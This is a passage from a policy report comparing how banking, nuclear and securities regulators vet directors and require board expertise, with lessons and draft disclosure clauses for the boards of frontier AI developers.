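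The UK government also wants to make conditional approvals easier. Regulators can already attach conditions or time limits to an approval, but this triggers a formal warning notice. The government found that the stigma of these notices discourages the use of conditional approvals. Under its plan, firms could request a conditional approval themselves and avoid the notice. This could help with temporary appointments, or with a candidate who is strong in one area and still learning another.

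Most of these changes need an act of Parliament, which the government has promised when time allows. The PRA and FCA published a first set of changes within their existing powers on the same day in April. British firms may have to submit fewer candidates to supervisors for review before appointing them, while large EU banks will have to submit more.

### The Co-operative Bank's chair

The best-known failure of British vetting happened under the previous regime. In 2010 Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and local politician, became chair of the Co-operative Bank. His only banking experience was about four years at a high-street bank after leaving school, some four decades earlier. The Co-operative Bank belonged to the Co-operative Group, a retail business owned by its members, whose elected representatives held seats on the bank's board. MPs later heard that Flowers had beaten candidates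 with more financial experience partly because he did well in psychometric tests.

The Financial Services Authority, the regulator at the time, interviewed Flowers and approved him. Its officials knew he was not a banker. They thought the chair's main task was to manage a large and difficult board, and they relied on two deputy chairs for the financial experience he lacked.

In 2013 the bank revealed that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, and the Co-operative Group lost control of it to investors who held its debt. That November, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked Flowers how large the bank's assets were. He said £3 billion, when the true figure was about £47 billion. A director does not need a career in finance to know this number, and a few factual questions while he was chair could have exposed how little he knew about the bank.

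A better-qualified chair might not have saved the bank. An independent review by Sir Christopher Kelly in 2014 found that the board lacked banking expertise and had not overseen the executives properly. But Kelly traced much of the damage to property loans that came with the takeover of the Britannia building society in 2009, before Flowers became chair. Experienced people were also running the bank day to day. In 2016 the PRA fined two of them, Barry Tootell and Keith Alderson, and barred them from senior posts at the firms it regulates. Tootell had been the bank's finance chief and then its chief executive, and Alderson had run its corporate banking division.

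Vetting also could not have caught what Flowers did after his appointment. The FCA banned him from the industry in 2018 for misusing the bank's phone and email while he was chair.

The regime introduced in 2016 addresses some of these weaknesses, though it was mainly a response to the wider banking crisis. A chair still needs prior approval and now has written responsibilities. Banks must obtain fuller references and review every year whether their senior managers are still fit for the job. These changes make it easier to discover misconduct and hold someone responsible for it. But finding out whether a candidate understands the bank still depends largely on the questions the bank and the regulators ask.

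The ECB's thresholds would have made Flowers's appointment harder, because he lacked ten years of recent relevant experience, but they would not have ruled it out. A bank can justify an inexperienced candidate by pointing to the strength of the rest of its board, and the British regulator accepted a similar argument in 2010. This flexibility helps banks appoint useful specialists such as cybersecurity experts, but it can also let through an unqualified chair, especially if supervisors are no stricter about the most powerful posts.

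### What AI developers lack

An authority that vetted the directors of AI developers could copy much of this procedure. A written assessment by the company, a search for conflicts of interest and an interview would work as well at OpenAI or Meta as at a bank. But the authority would lack three things that bank supervisors rely on.

Bank supervisors broadly agree on what a bank director should know, and they can test that knowledge against published accounts, capital rules and a long record of bank failures. For example, an interviewer can check a candidate's answer about a bank's capital. But if the interviewer asked whether an AI model's safeguards were adequate, two respected researchers might give opposite answers, and there might be no way to show that either was incompetent.

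A bank also needs a licence, and supervisors can withdraw it. In 2025, according to the ECB, national authorities began to withdraw the licences of two smaller banks, one of which had seriously breached money-laundering and governance rules. Supervisors rarely need to go this far over a single director, but the possibility gives banks a reason to cooperate when supervisors raise doubts informally. US law does not require AI developers to hold a comparable licence, so a regulator would need another way to enforce its decisions about directors, such as fines or a power to remove them.

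Finally, banks can draw on a large pool of experienced people. The ECB directly supervised 112 banking groups in 2025, and the thousands of smaller banks, insurers and auditors around them train future directors. The leading American AI developers have only about fifty directors between them, and many specialists in frontier models have ties to these companies. The ECB has also seen hundreds of similar cases, so it can tell when a director has promised too little time. An AI supervisor with a handful of appointments a year could interview every candidate at length, but for a long time it would have little to compare them with.

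## How are nuclear plant managers and the boards of nuclear licensees qualified?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) focuses on the people who run each plant and endorses an industry standard for their education and experience. Inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examine the board of the licensee, the company that holds the licence to operate a nuclear site and is responsible for its safety, but the ONR sets almost no education or experience requirements for directors. Neither regulator approves directors individually, whereas the ECB does so at large banks.

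### The American standard for plant staff

The standard, ANSI/ANS-3.1, comes from a committee of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, and covers posts from plant manager to technician. The American Nuclear Society (2022) quoted its entry for the supervisor of reactor engineering, who needs a bachelor's degree in engineering or a related science and four years of related experience, some of it at a nuclear plant. The supervisor must also have taken part in events such as refuelling a reactor and raising it from 10 to 100 percent power. An employer can check this participation against a plant's records, but would find it much harder to verify that someone is an "AI safety expert".

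The NRC's *Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.8, endorses the standard's 2014 edition, with some exceptions, as one acceptable way to meet the NRC's regulations. The standard is not law, so a company may use another method if it can justify it, and existing plants may keep following older guidance that the NRC accepted. The American Nuclear Society reaffirmed the 2014 edition in March 2025.

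The standard has changed several times. The 1971 edition called for the person in charge of radiation protection to have at least five years' experience in that field at a nuclear reactor, according to the NRC's *Clarification of Regulatory Guide 1.8 on Qualification of Radiation Protection Manager*. By 1977 the NRC had decided that the 1971 qualifications for this post were not appropriate.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A presidential commission questioned whether every electric utility had the technical expertise and managerial ability to run a nuclear plant. It recommended that companies meet higher standards of organisation and management before getting a licence.

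The next edition of the standard, in 1981, took account of the accident and recommended that the plant manager or the manager's principal alternate hold a senior operator's licence, or have held one for a similar reactor. This licence allows a person to direct the staff at a reactor's controls. However, the NRC's revised guide of 1987 endorsed the 1981 edition for only five kinds of post, in plant operations and radiation protection. For plant managers, the NRC kept the 1971 edition until its *Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) endorsed the 1993 edition.

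The 1993 edition gave plant managers four ways to show that they understood how the plant worked. A member of an online forum for nuclear workers quoted them in *Certificates for License?* (brettj22, 2015). A manager could hold a senior operator's licence, have held one in the past, have a certificate of equivalent knowledge, or have "plant operational knowledge consistent with the requirements of the Plant Manager's job". The NRC rejected an equivalent of the last option for operations managers but not for plant managers, so the most senior person at the plant could qualify under the vaguest of the four.

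Under the 2019 guide, either the middle manager in charge of operations or a senior manager responsible for operations must hold a senior operator's licence. The guide also limits temporary appointments of unqualified middle managers to one year and calls for each to have a qualified assistant. It does so because NRC inspectors had found unqualified people managing radiation protection at some plants, including "temporary" appointees who had stayed so long that they seemed permanent. An expertise rule for AI developers would need a similar limit to stop a company from leaving its expert seat empty or filling it with a series of stand-ins.

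In 1993, following a court decision, the NRC made training programmes compulsory for operators, technicians, shift supervisors and engineering staff, but not for plant managers.

More changes may follow, because President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to overhaul its rules within 18 months. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that officials expected to meet the November deadline. Power Magazine described a July proposal that combines 17 measures and would amend the parts of the regulations that Regulatory Guide 1.8 interprets.

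### Why the NRC decided against licensing managers

After Three Mile Island, Congress told the NRC to study whether plant managers and senior company officers should need a personal licence. The NRC (1982) recommended against it, based partly on 68 interviews conducted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a contractor.

Interviewees could describe quite specifically what a plant manager should know, but they often doubted that anyone could assess management skill objectively, and most wanted to avoid written exams. Most preferred the industry to certify each company's management training instead of testing individuals. The Oak Ridge study also argued that an operator's licence should not be compulsory for managers, because their technical duties usually shrink as their managerial ones grow.

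The NRC also looked for precedents at nine federal agencies and found none that licensed people for managerial ability. The Coast Guard came closest. It examined the masters of merchant ships on subjects such as seamanship and marine law but did not test management, even though that was most of a master's job. The US Navy demanded more of future commanders of nuclear submarines. They took a seven-and-a-half-hour final exam and answered questions on reactor safety before a four-member board, but these exams also mainly tested technical knowledge.

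NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky disagreed with the recommendation, arguing that the plant manager had more responsibility than anyone else on the staff and should therefore hold a licence. The interviews were weak evidence against his view, because 35 of the 68 were with people from utilities or the industry's institute, some of whom would have needed the licence themselves. However, the NRC's inspectors and the outside specialists in assessing managers also opposed expanding the NRC's role.

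Gilinsky's argument still seems reasonable for a manager's technical knowledge of a reactor, which an exam can test, but an exam would not show whether the manager would shut the reactor down when doing so was expensive.

### What the NRC checks at headquarters

When a company applies for a reactor licence or wants to take one over, the NRC also reviews its corporate organisation. The NRC's *Management and Technical Support Organization* (1999) tells reviewers to ensure that corporate management is "involved with, informed of, and dedicated to" safety. They look at organisation charts, lines of authority, staff numbers and the qualifications of technical support staff, and they may visit the headquarters. When an operating licence is transferred, they concentrate on what the new owner would change. The Standard Review Plan had no guidance on reviewing buyers' technical qualifications until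 the 1999 revision, according to the NRC's *Proposed Revision to Standard Review Plan (NUREG-0800), Chapter 13* (1999).

The company should also name one corporate officer responsible for nuclear activities, with no other duties that might distract from safety. The EU's code for AI developers similarly limits the other duties of the executive who monitors risk.

The 1999 plan has no acceptance criteria for what the board of directors knows. A separate regulation requires corporate applicants to give the NRC their directors' names and citizenship, because US law restricts foreign control of reactors, but it doesn't require them to show that the directors understand nuclear safety.

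### How British inspectors examine a board

*Corporate Governance for Safety* (Stenhoff, 2023; NS-TAST-GD-104) sets out how ONR inspectors should judge a licensee's board. The guide warns that other matters can divert "experienced and otherwise competent directors" from a company's most serious hazards. It therefore covers how much attention directors give to safety as well as what they know about it.

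Under the guide, a board should understand the safety risks its company manages, but directors need no particular degree or number of years in the industry. The test applies mainly to the board as a whole, which needs a high level of understanding of the business. A licensee should also be able to explain how it applies two licence conditions to its directors. One covers training, and the other allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that affects safety.

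*Corporate Governance for Safety* (Shaw, 2024), a conference paper, describes licensee boards from an ONR inspector's point of view. A typical board has an independent chair, a chief executive, a finance director and several non-executives. The ONR does not prescribe this composition, but it expects new directors to have an induction that covers the site's hazards. In Shaw's own view, experience from other industries should supplement the board's nuclear experience, not replace it.

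Inspectors read board agendas to see how often safety comes up. The guide does not specify how many hours a board should spend on it, but says a board usually cannot control safety risks through a single meeting. Most licensees' boards have a committee that deals with safety in more depth. In Shaw's experience, these committees work best when all their members are independent non-executives.

A full assessment normally takes place no more than once in five years. Inspectors look sooner when a company first applies for a licence, needs a new one, changes owners, significantly changes its operations or its board, or moves to a different level of regulatory attention. They read board papers, talk to directors and internal auditors, and watch a board meeting, though the company may ask them to attend only the items on safety. The guide suggests questions such as these:

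- How does the choice of directors ensure that the board understands safety matters?
- Who gives the board independent challenge?
- How does the board know that the safety information it receives is reliable?
- Could executives' bonuses encourage staff to report fewer accidents?

An inspector could put the same questions to an AI developer's board with little change. The question about bonuses comes from Shaw's experience of seeing managers discuss at length whether to report an injury that obviously met the criteria, because the company had set a target for reducing such reports. He also cites BP, where a refinery explosion in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. An inquiry found that bonuses at BP's American refineries took account of workers' personal safety but gave little incentive to prevent major accidents. An AI developer that rewarded executives for having few reported incidents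 would risk discouraging managers from reporting them.

Shaw also warns about reports that reduce nuclear safety to a red, amber or green label. He advises directors to visit the plant shortly before a board meeting, talk to workers without managers present, and check a reported figure against the state of the equipment. At an AI developer, a director could meet the staff who test models and compare their raw results with the summary in the board papers.

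The assessment also covers ownership. The parent company's representatives should not dominate the licensee's board, and the licensee must be able to shut down a reactor without asking the parent. Some frontier AI developers are also part of larger groups, such as xAI within SpaceX, but no equivalent law gives them the power to stop a training run against the parent's wishes.

### What happens after a poor assessment

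Inspectors usually share their findings with the board as examples of good practice and points to consider. They can take enforcement action if the company has broken a legal requirement, but according to Shaw, they more often give advice. This may help directors speak openly, but it also means that a board with serious weaknesses could receive only advice.

The licence gives the ONR some influence between assessments. One condition requires the company to control any organisational change that could affect safety, and the ONR applies this to the board. If the only director with experience of running reactors retires, the company has to consider what the board would lose and how to manage the risk.

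Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, prosecutors can also personally charge a director whose neglect contributed to a company's safety offence, and a court can then disqualify that person from running companies. Stenhoff notes that directors cannot escape a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they never hear about safety problems. A British nuclear director therefore has more reason to ask questions than a director in Delaware, where damages for carelessness are rare.

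The system's greatest weakness may be that inspectors and non-executives seldom meet. Shaw says they may have no contact outside these assessments, and he suggests that boards invite the ONR to present its view of the company directly. Otherwise, non-executives hear about the regulator's concerns mostly through management.

### Internal oversight and peer review

Boards in both countries can also use specialists who are independent of the plant's managers. British licensees must have a nuclear safety committee to advise them, and Stenhoff tells inspectors to ask whether an internal regulator or audit team reports to the board on nuclear risks.

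The US NRC's 2000 guide recommended at least five years' experience in their own specialty for members of a plant's independent review group. The group's head needed six years of managerial and technical support experience, broad enough to recognise when a problem was beyond the company's expertise and call in consultants. The head's standard would be a sensible minimum for the chair of an AI developer's safety committee, who cannot be an expert in everything from cyberattacks to deceptive models.

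American utilities also check each other. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site, usually about every two years. INPO grades each plant confidentially, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades. INPO also accredits training programmes. Since the Chernobyl accident, the World Association of Nuclear Operators has organised similar reviews in other countries. It also reviews companies' headquarters.

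Peer review can extend to a company's senior executives. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's senior management, and in 1988 the company's president resigned and its chief executive retired early. But INPO had known about problems at Peach Bottom for years, and the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it.

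This kind of review might be harder to organise among AI developers. In the 1980s most American utilities had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing a visiting team how they worked. They also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may suffer from each other's accidents too, but they compete for customers and researchers and would not want a rival's staff to study their unreleased models.

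### Does it work?

American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s. Qualification rules may have helped, but equipment, training and ownership changed over the same period, so the rules' effect is hard to isolate. There is less evidence on boards. According to Shaw, research the ONR commissioned in 2023 concluded that poor corporate governance appears to contribute to poor safety performance. It also found that researchers had not yet established how good governance leads to good performance.

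Serious failures have happened under experienced managers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The company's investigation blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and doing the minimum to satisfy regulators. The managers had missed or explained away signs of the leak for years.

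Fukushima raises more doubts about technical expertise. In 2008, engineers at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres, much higher than the plant's defences, could hit the site. Sakae Muto, a senior executive who had spent his career in nuclear power, asked outside engineers to study the matter further instead of ordering new defences. The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and faulted both TEPCO and its regulators.

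Muto had the knowledge to understand the estimate, but he thought it was too uncertain to act on. Japanese courts acquitted him of criminal negligence, most recently in 2025, so it would be unfair to call this simple recklessness. The case suggests that even a technically qualified director may respond to an alarming but disputed forecast by asking for more research. Directors of AI developers will probably see many such forecasts.

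These cases support the ONR's decision to look at how a board makes decisions as well as what its members know. They do not prove that qualifications are useless, because inquiries seldom examine accidents that competent managers prevented.

### What an AI developer could copy

Nuclear qualifications depend on plants staying much the same for decades. The NRC recommends that first-time radiation protection managers spend six months at a site before taking charge, so that they learn where the important equipment is and how it behaves. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and their staff cannot inspect a model's workings the way an engineer inspects a valve. If only work with modern language models counted, requiring five years' experience, as the 1971 edition did for radiation protection managers, would exclude nearly everyone who has tested one. A looser definition would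 count years spent on systems that are now obsolete.

Reactor operators also train on full-scale simulators of their control rooms, where instructors can stage a known accident and see whether the crew responds correctly. An AI developer could run exercises for its directors on scenarios such as the theft of a model or warning signs during a training run. The exercises could show whether directors asked for the right evidence and knew who had the authority to stop a training run. But the examiners might disagree about the right technical response, because nobody has experienced most of the accidents AI researchers worry about.

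The nuclear industry had worldwide operating experience, and the people who wrote its standards could revise them after accidents such as Three Mile Island. AI developers have many examples of models misbehaving, but few serious accidents from which to work out what a competent director would have noticed in advance.

The British approach depends less on these advantages. An inspector can read a board's agendas, watch how directors discuss a safety paper and ask how they know its figures are reliable, even while experts disagree about how dangerous the technology is. A regulator could therefore start examining AI developers' boards before anyone had agreed on a qualification for directors. It would need inspectors able to recognise a weak safety argument, and the legal power to attend meetings and demand improvements. The ONR gets this power from nuclear site laws and licences.

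## Where does US law ask for experts on boards, and why was the cybersecurity rule dropped?

Two US federal rules come close to the expertise requirement that Fan and Nguyen want for AI startups. Listed companies must disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert, and large banks must put someone with experience of managing risk on their risk committee. In March 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, proposed that companies name any directors with cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the proposal in July 2023.

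These rules differ mainly in what a company must do if it has no expert. Under the cybersecurity proposal, it could have said nothing. Under the audit committee rule, it must disclose that it has no expert and explain why. A bank must appoint one.

### Which AI developers the SEC's rules cover

The SEC's disclosure rules cover Alphabet and Meta, which have been listed for years, and two companies that listed in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on June 12 (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). Anthropic listed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI sent the SEC confidential draft paperwork in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026) but had not listed by early December. An expertise rule in securities law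 would therefore not yet apply to OpenAI. It would apply to any new developer only once the company listed, perhaps years after it had begun training dangerous models.

All four listed developers trade on Nasdaq. A controlled company such as SpaceX or Meta does not need independent pay and nomination committees, but its audit committee must still be made up entirely of independent directors (Reuters, *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control*, 2026). A safety committee modelled on the audit committee could provide the same protection against a dominant founder if lawmakers also required all its members to be independent, even at controlled companies.

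### The audit committee financial expert

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 407 of the act, now in the U.S. Code, directed the SEC to make companies disclose whether their audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if not, why not. Congress largely let the SEC define who counts as an expert.

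The SEC's (2002) first proposal, in October, was strict. It would have required a company to disclose the number and names of the experts on its audit committee, most of whom would have been accountants, auditors or finance chiefs. The SEC received more than 200 comment letters on the proposal and related rules. The definition of an expert drew more comments than any other issue, mostly from people who thought it too narrow. Some companies objected that they had excellent audit committees but no member who would qualify.

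In January 2003 the SEC (2003) widened the definition in its final rule. An expert still needs all five attributes, but three of them became easier to meet.

| Subject | Proposal, October 2002 | Final rule, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles and financial statements | Understanding | Understanding |
| Estimates and reserves, such as money set aside for bad debts | Experience applying accounting principles to items comparable to the company's own | Ability to assess how the principles apply in general |
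| Work with financial statements | Experience preparing or auditing statements that raise comparable issues | Experience preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating statements of comparable breadth and complexity, or actively supervising people who do |
| Internal controls over financial reporting | Experience | Understanding |
| What an audit committee does | Understanding | Understanding |

The final rule gives four ways to acquire these attributes. A person may have worked as a finance chief, chief accountant, controller, auditor or public accountant, or in a similar job. They may instead have actively supervised someone in such a job, or have overseen or assessed how companies and accountants prepare, audit or evaluate accounts, as some regulators do. The fourth way is "other relevant experience", which the company must briefly describe. The SEC said that expertise should come from experience,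 not merely education.

The SEC widened the definition partly because it thought people who scrutinise accounts for a living can be as useful as people who prepare them. Investment bankers, venture capitalists and financial analysts often read accounts sceptically, so the SEC thought them well prepared to question management. The equivalent at an AI developer would be to accept people who have reviewed safety tests for a government or an outside evaluator, as well as people who have built models.

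Commenters also warned the SEC that in industries with unusual accounting, such as insurance, almost everyone with the required experience might have ties to a competitor. The SEC therefore dropped the requirement for experience with estimates like the company's own and asked only for general ability. A definition of AI safety expertise that required work on the newest models would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because only a few companies train them.

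Even under the wider definition, a chief executive does not qualify just because the finance chief reports to them. To count as an active supervisor, the executive must have helped to resolve accounting questions and have comparable general expertise. A similar test would stop an AI developer from naming a retired executive as an expert only because their company had a research laboratory.

A board must also decide whether it has an expert, and can't just list its members' qualifications and leave readers to judge. The SEC refused to let several members qualify together by each meeting part of the definition, because Congress had written "at least 1 member". But a company without an expert can explain which parts of the definition its members meet.

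SpaceX's choice shows how the wider definition works. Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* reported before the listing that SpaceX expected Randy Glein, a co-founder of the investment firm DFJ Growth, to chair its audit committee and serve as its financial expert. Glein had been finance chief of FeedBurner, a private internet company. The 2002 proposal gave automatic weight to that job only at companies that reported to the SEC, so SpaceX's board would have had to judge his experience similar enough. The final rule counts both that job and an investor's analysis of accounts. SpaceX classed Glein as independent, although he had been an observer on its board for more than 16 years. That familiarity may help him, but may also make him slower to doubt the company's managers.

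### Protecting the expert from extra liability

Many companies feared that a named expert would be the first person investors sued after an accounting scandal, and that good candidates would refuse the role. They had some reason to worry, because Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over false statements in the documents for a share sale and holds experts to a stricter standard for the parts they vouch for.

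The SEC kept the requirement to name the expert but added a safe harbour, a provision that protects people from liability. Under it, naming a director as the audit committee financial expert does not make them an "expert" under Section 11 or add to their duties or liability. Nor does it reduce the other directors' duties, so they cannot leave the accounts to their colleague.

This protection applies to the title of expert but does not extend to the director's actual expertise. In the *Emerging Communications* case a year later, the Delaware judge considered what a director with financial training should have recognised. If an AI rule included a safe harbour, courts could probably still ask what a trained researcher should have noticed in a test report. Lawmakers could extend the protection to cover actual knowledge, but then the best-informed director would have less reason to speak up.

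### What disclosure does to a company without an expert

A company can comply with Section 407 without having a financial expert, as long as it discloses that it has none and explains why. The pressure to appoint one comes from shareholders, who might vote against directors or sell their shares, and from the embarrassment of having to explain.

Nasdaq's listing rules require at least one member of the audit committee to have a background that makes them financially sophisticated. Experience as a chief executive with financial responsibilities can be enough. The SEC's test is stricter, but a listed company only has to disclose whether anyone passes it.

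Shareholder pressure is weakest where one person controls the vote. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its share sale, says that Musk can choose a majority of the board through a special class of shares he controls. If SpaceX reported that it had no AI safety expert, other investors could complain or sell, but they could not elect one. The same is true at Meta and Anthropic. Disclosure could still help regulators, journalists and the company's own staff.

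### A risk expert at large banks

Congress went further with banks. Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, ordered the Federal Reserve to make large banking groups set up a risk committee that includes a risk management expert. The requirement originally covered publicly traded groups with at least $10 billion in assets, and Congress raised that threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

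The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)* requires the risk committees of large bank holding companies to include at least one member with "experience in identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). One part of the regulation, *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies*, covers companies with at least $50 billion but less than $100 billion in assets, and another part sets the same membership requirement for those with $100 billion or more.

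Regulation YY does not specify a degree, job title or number of years of experience. The committee's chair must not have worked for the group in the past three years or be an immediate family member of a recent executive officer. The committee must meet and receive reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly, and keep full records of its decisions.

The independence conditions apply only to the chair, not to the experienced member. One director could fill both roles, but a bank could also pair an independent chair who knows little about risk with an expert who has close ties to management. The same rule would leave a serious loophole for an AI developer, since the directors who know most about its models may be its own executives.

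A 2019 edition of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations left out the word "financial" and required experience of "large, complex firms", so a bank could have chosen someone who had managed risk at an airline or an electric utility. The Code still uses the broader phrase for foreign banking organisations with assets between $50 billion and $100 billion, which must certify every year that a committee of their global board has a member with that experience.

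In October 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed extending the idea to smaller banks, those with at least $10 billion in assets, but its standard was vaguer. The experienced member would have needed experience managing risks at a firm "commensurate with" the bank's size, business model, complexity and risk profile. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* remarked that this "doesn't exactly nail it down". The proposal never became final.

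Vague wording does less harm in banking than it might elsewhere, because Federal Reserve examiners inspect these groups regularly. If a bank named someone who seemed to have too little experience, the examiners could object in private, and the Federal Reserve could eventually order a change. Without such a supervisor, the same wording would leave the choice almost entirely to the company.

### What the cybersecurity proposal would have required

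The SEC's proposal of March 2022 was the mildest of the three. It would have added Item 407(j) to Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. According to JD Supra's summary, a company with a cybersecurity expert on its board would have had to name the director and fully describe the expertise. The information would have appeared in the annual report and the documents shareholders receive before electing directors.

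The proposal left expertise undefined because the SEC thought cybersecurity skills were too varied. Instead, it listed things for companies to consider, including previous work in cybersecurity, a degree or certification, and knowledge of areas such as security engineering or responding to attacks. The list was not exhaustive, and no item was compulsory. The proposal also included a safe harbour for directors named as experts, much like the one for financial experts.

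According to the SEC's final rule (2023), supporters who commented on the proposal, including some investors, wrote that board expertise was a useful starting point for judging how a company handled cyber risk, and that shareholders needed the information to vote on directors. One group of academics submitted its own study in support.

Many opponents argued that cyber risk was not fundamentally different from the other risks directors oversee. Boards face a changing range of risks, they said, and need people with broad judgment more than a specialist in each risk. Others thought the SEC was interfering in how companies ran their security.

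Opponents also raised practical objections:

- Companies would feel pressure to appoint experts, and there were too few to go round, especially for smaller companies.
- Boards might become less diverse if they all recruited from the same small group.
- Money spent on an expert director might come out of the budget for security.
- Foreign governments might spy on the named directors, or hackers might try to embarrass them.

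These commenters worried about pressure to appoint experts even though the proposal didn't require companies to appoint any. If these commenters were right, a disclosure rule alone would have changed who joined boards, and an AI version might do the same, for better or worse. The shortage would be different, though, because thousands of companies would have competed for cybersecurity experts, while a rule for the leading AI developers would create demand for perhaps a dozen people, drawn from a much smaller group with more conflicts of interest.

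Some opponents suggested that a company could instead show competence by naming the outside experts its board relied on, reporting how often directors met the head of information security, or listing the training directors had taken. Commenters on both sides mostly liked the safe harbour. Two asked the SEC to define expertise, and one of them wanted to require professional certification.

### Why the SEC dropped it

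The SEC gave three connected reasons for dropping the rule in July 2023. Management designs and runs most of a company's cybersecurity, so specialist knowledge matters most among managers. Directors with broad skills in risk and strategy often oversee this work well without being specialists, as they do in other technical areas. And information about directors' cybersecurity expertise might not be material (important to a reasonable investor) for every company.

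The SEC also thought that if a company had decided it needed an expert director to manage cyber risk, the company would probably mention this when describing how it managed that risk.

The SEC stated these points as judgments, and its explanation cites no study showing that generalist directors oversee technical work well. Commenters had made much the same argument about accounting in 2002, saying that an audit committee only oversees the accounts and can hire experts when needed. The SEC could not accept it then, because Congress had already decided that companies must disclose whether they had a financial expert. Congress had passed no such law for cybersecurity, though members had introduced bills to do so since 2015.

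The SEC's reasons apply to AI developers to varying degrees. Managers, rather than directors, do run the tests on a new model, but their expertise doesn't remove the worry, common at AI developers, that they will approve a model because a delay would be expensive. The SEC's confidence in generalists is also easier to share in cybersecurity, where a company can compare its security with recognised standards and learn from many past attacks. Directors of AI developers have fewer standards and past incidents to draw on.

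The argument about materiality is weakest when applied to frontier AI developers. The SEC was writing one rule for every listed company, from software firms to restaurant chains, and it asked what investors needed to know. A law for AI developers could cover only the handful of companies where the subject clearly matters. Its main purpose would be to protect the public, including from harms that a company might never have to pay for.

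### What the SEC kept, and what has happened since

The final cybersecurity rule still requires companies to describe how they identify and manage material cyber risks. They must explain how the board oversees those risks, name any committee responsible and say how it receives information. They must also describe the role and relevant expertise of the managers in charge. The law firm Mintz wrote in its summary, *SEC Adopts Final Cybersecurity Rules for Public Companies* (2023), that disclosure about managers was probably more useful than disclosure about directors, because managers make the daily decisions.

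The commissioners passed the rule by three votes to two, along party lines, according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*. The Democratic majority that dropped the item on directors therefore favoured more cybersecurity disclosure in general.

Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Declines to Require Identification of Cybersecurity Expertise on Board* found that a third of the top 25 companies highlighted cybersecurity expertise in a director's biography, but only a handful explained specifically how the director had acquired it. Item 401(e) of Regulation S-K already requires companies to describe each director's business experience and the qualifications that led the board to choose them, but it lets companies decide which skills to emphasise.

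Since then the SEC has moved towards asking companies to disclose less. In January 2026 its chair opened a review of all of Regulation S-K and asked for comments by April 13. Atkins (2026) said in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that the aim was to get material information from companies without compelling them to disclose immaterial information. Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested simplifying the cybersecurity item, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

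In May the SEC proposed to simplify the categories that determine how much a company must disclose. Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* reported that the top category would start at $2 billion in publicly held shares, up from $700 million, and that newly listed companies would have lighter disclosure duties. If the SEC adopts the proposal, Anthropic and SpaceX might have less to disclose for a time, despite their size.

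The financial expert rule is still in force. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would amend six items of Regulation S-K, but not the items on cybersecurity or audit committee experts. The present SEC seems unlikely to add a disclosure rule on AI expertise unless Congress orders it to, as Congress did for financial experts in 2002.

### Three draft clauses for AI developers

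Congress could base an AI rule on any of these models. A federal law would apply wherever a developer was incorporated, and it could cover OpenAI if it were not limited to companies listed on a stock exchange.

A clause based on the cybersecurity proposal might read:

> A developer whose board includes a director with expertise in AI safety shall name that director in its annual report and describe the expertise.

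This would require very little. Anthropic would probably name its chief executive and its president, and a developer with no expert could leave the subject out. Readers could draw conclusions from the omission, but a company could improve its image by describing almost any technology executive as an expert, because the clause doesn't define the term. Companies without listed shares would also need somewhere to publish the report, such as the website where California already requires them to post their safety frameworks.

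The Sarbanes-Oxley model requires more drafting, because a company can't explain the absence of an expert until the law says what an expert is:

> (1) Each year, a developer shall disclose whether its board has determined that the committee overseeing safety includes at least one AI safety expert. The developer shall name the expert and disclose whether the expert is independent of management. A developer without an expert shall explain why. (2) An AI safety expert is a person who, through experience, (a) understands how developers train, test and safeguard frontier models; (b) can assess whether evidence supports a claim that a model is safe to train, use or release; (c) has conducted, reviewed or actively supervised safety tests of comparable complexity; (d) understands the controls that put a safety framework into practice; and (e) understands the committee's role. (3) Naming an expert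 does not increase that director's duties or liability, or reduce those of other directors.

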